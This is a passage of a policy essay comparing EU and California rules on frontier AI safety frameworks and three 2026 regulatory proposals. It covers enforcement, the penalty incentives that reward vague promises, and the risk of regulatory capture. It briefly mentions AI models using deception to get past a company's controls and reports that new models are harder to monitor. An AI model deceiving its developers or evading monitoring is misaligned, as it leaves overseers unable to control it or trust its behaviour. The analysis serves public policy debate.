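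The Code also has some provisions for unexpected risks. Signatories must run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, which they can define by time, stage of development, or who can use the model. They must also reassess their framework after a serious incident or near miss that suggests one of their models poses an unacceptable risk. The incident can involve another company's model if it is similar to theirs, so OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face could have obliged Anthropic to review its own framework.

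California's duty to report incidents is much narrower. Because the breach caused no deaths or injuries, OpenAI would have had to report it only if its models had used deception to get past the company's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law's drafters could not have known in 2025 which details would matter. The broader requirement to manage risks from internal use does cover such a breach, but how well it does so depends on the company's own framework.

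California's law has looser rules for amending a safety plan than Anthropic sets for itself. A company may publish a material change and its reasons up to 30 days after making the change, and no official has to accept those reasons. The European Code's state-of-the-art requirement is stricter, but it wouldn't stop the whole industry from lowering its standards together.

### A precise promise costs more

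A careful company that makes a specific promise can face more legal risk than a less careful one that makes a vague promise. Suppose a company promises that two people will approve every use of its model weights, and keeps that promise 997 times out of 1,000. Its own records would contain evidence of three breaches, and it could owe California up to $3 million if a court counted each one separately. (The law doesn't explain how to count violations.) If another company promised "appropriate access controls" and never required a second approval, prosecutors would struggle to show that it had broken any promise.

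The same applies to capability thresholds. A court can tell whether a company broke a promise to stop development when a model passes a named test, but it has much less to enforce if the company only promised to "consider" stopping. Similarly, a gap in filtering like the one Anthropic found in its contractors' conversations would breach a promise to filter every conversation, but would probably not breach a promise to filter "where appropriate".

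The fines alone give companies only a small incentive to be vague. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million, California's maximum penalty for one violation, in less than an hour. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis in the California Legislature's records. If keeping a promise would delay a product at a cost of $50 million, a $1 million fine is unlikely to change the decision. But a company also has to consider the publicity of a lawsuit and how investors or customers might use a finding against it.

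Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements. It keeps this separate from its RSP, which it describes as a voluntary policy that may go beyond those requirements or differ from them. OpenAI also keeps its Preparedness Framework separate from its legal framework. A company can therefore make ambitious promises in one document and limit its legal exposure in the other.

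There are innocent explanations too. Anthropic's RSP contains recommendations for the whole industry, which would make little sense as legal duties of one company, and a single compliance document can serve several governments. The laws also cannot have caused most of the vagueness in company frameworks, because the twelve that SaferAI's researchers scored in late 2025 already used phrases such as "as appropriate" before SB 53 took effect. Scoring the new compliance documents by the same method would be a better test, since the scores should show whether companies have moved their measurable promises into the voluntary documents.

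The separation may also give Anthropic less protection than it appears to. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk, so the Attorney General could argue that the RSP is one too. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. A false statement in a Risk Report could therefore lead to a penalty even if the promises in the RSP can't be enforced. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which protects honest mistakes but also gives a company a defence.

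The incentive to be vague is weaker in Europe because the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever they promise in their frameworks. A vague framework could even count against a developer. But the requirement only discourages vagueness if the regulator has the staff and evidence to judge whether a developer has done enough.

### Enforcement so far

The European Commission's powers over the most advanced models came into force on 2 August 2026. It can require developers to reduce a risk, or ask them to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. But the Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and plans to use its formal powers where those discussions aren't enough.

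The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of the most advanced models had to answer extra questions about their duties on serious risks. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed since, and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

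Uuk also describes an open letter urging European leaders to use the rest of the Commission's powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Northern Rock's supervisors also had broad powers but used them too rarely. The letter's signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Its capacity to do so looked limited that summer. The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A team that size may be able to find a weak argument in a long report, but it can't routinely repeat every major developer's tests.

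Not every company has signed the full Code. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to show its compliance in another way.

California's most prominent action is its lawsuit seeking court-ordered safeguards at OpenAI. SB 53 provides for fines when a company breaks its own framework, but not for such an order, so the state is presumably relying on other law. If so, the case shows how little SB 53 lets the state do about a framework that was inadequate from the start.

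### Three proposals from 2026

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) each published a proposal to fill this gap. All three proposals would restrict development as well as require reports, but they differ in what would trigger the restriction and who would decide whether a company had met the conditions.

Amodei's November outline for legislation is based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing the frontier. Under it, the government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

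The advantage of a fixed wait is that nobody has to judge when it should end. If a company produced a new generation every 180 days, a 90-day wait would extend the cycle to 270 days and slow progress by a third, assuming none of the work overlapped. But somebody would still have to decide whether a model was "much stronger", and the wait would end even if the company had learned nothing reassuring. The other principles therefore matter more for safety, since they would let people outside the company examine its evidence.

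OpenAI's proposal of 30 November is closer to the original idea of capability thresholds. It would limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities and raise the limit as confidence in safety grows. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor the model.

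OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as someone choosing among ten equally likely words, and a better model scores lower. The score takes little computation, but companies would have to use the same text and count words in the same way for their results to be comparable. It is also a very indirect measure of the danger, since two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in how easy they are to monitor.

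OpenAI hasn't specified the first threshold, what evidence would pass the monitoring check, or who would judge that evidence. Without a judge, its proposal would leave each company to approve its own safeguards, even if all the companies had agreed on a measurable threshold for when to justify them.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that a federal regulator set binding minimum standards for every company's framework and update them on a fixed cycle. The plan would cover developers that had trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each framework would need thresholds based on model behaviour or test results, and conditions for stopping. If people disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment would stop until they resolved the dispute.

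Government examiners would check whether the company was following its framework and, separately, whether the framework was good enough. SB 53 lets the state enforce only compliance with the framework. If examiners also judged its quality, companies would gain much less from being vague, because they couldn't satisfy the examiners merely by promising little. Private verifiers might eventually help check compliance, but the government would always decide whether the framework was good enough.

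ARI also provides for dangers that the standards miss. Senior officials could order a halt, which would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This limits the government's power to stop a company on a hunch, but such evidence might be hard to produce in time. METR needed weeks of access to reach a qualified view about Anthropic's research, and a judge might find a threat from automated research no easier to assess.

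Companies would file confidential reports on automated research every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change. ARI wants the filings to rely mainly on figures that auditors can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work. Its proposal would not penalise a company for a truthful disclosure alone. That would reduce but not remove the pressure Karnofsky described, because the same disclosure could still trigger a burdensome duty under the company's framework.

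To prevent drift, ARI would never let a new cycle of standards reduce the public's margin of safety. Regulators could replace an outdated technical requirement if the result was at least as safe. The rule is sensible in principle, but regulators would first have to measure the margin, which nobody can yet do reliably for a frontier model. An official unsure of the margin might keep a useless test for years to avoid appearing to lower the standard.

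### Would the leading companies control the rules?

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which is regulation that comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. There is reason to worry about this. ARI notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, and all three would benefit from rules that new competitors found too expensive to follow.

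If compliance cost every developer $20 million a year, it would take 0.2% of revenue at a company with revenue of $10 billion, and 4% at one that had just passed California's $500 million threshold. Under ARI's plan, a new company with no revenue could be covered once it had spent $100 million on training, so compliance could add 20% to that cost.

One reply is that these laws exempt most small developers. California's main duties apply only to companies with large revenues, and the European Code allows simpler compliance for smaller ones. A limit on capability would also bind the most advanced companies first, giving others time to catch up. This reply is weaker if the others later face the same wait, because the leaders could then stay ahead.

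The history of SB 53 complicates the accusation that businesses turn regulation against their competitors. Opposition led legislators to weaken the bill and raise its revenue threshold. At an earlier stage, the California Assembly recorded that the state's Chamber of Commerce and a group of technology trade organisations opposed the bill unless it was amended. Business influence can therefore also weaken a law, and leaving companies to write their own rules gives them even more control.

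ARI also objects to the current alternative in Washington, claiming that the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models on criteria it hasn't specified. If that is right, companies already need official approval, without published standards or a clear way to challenge a refusal. Officials would find it easier to favour a particular company under those conditions than under public rules.

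Published rules can still favour whoever helped to write them. ARI would let developers contribute evidence but reserve the decisions for the regulator. If private verifiers joined the system, companies would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could depend too heavily on one client. ARI would also limit how staff move between the examiners and the companies they examine. Similar precautions would help with OpenAI's proposal. The company has suggested how to measure progress towards the first threshold, so somebody else should decide where that threshold lies and whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough to pass it.
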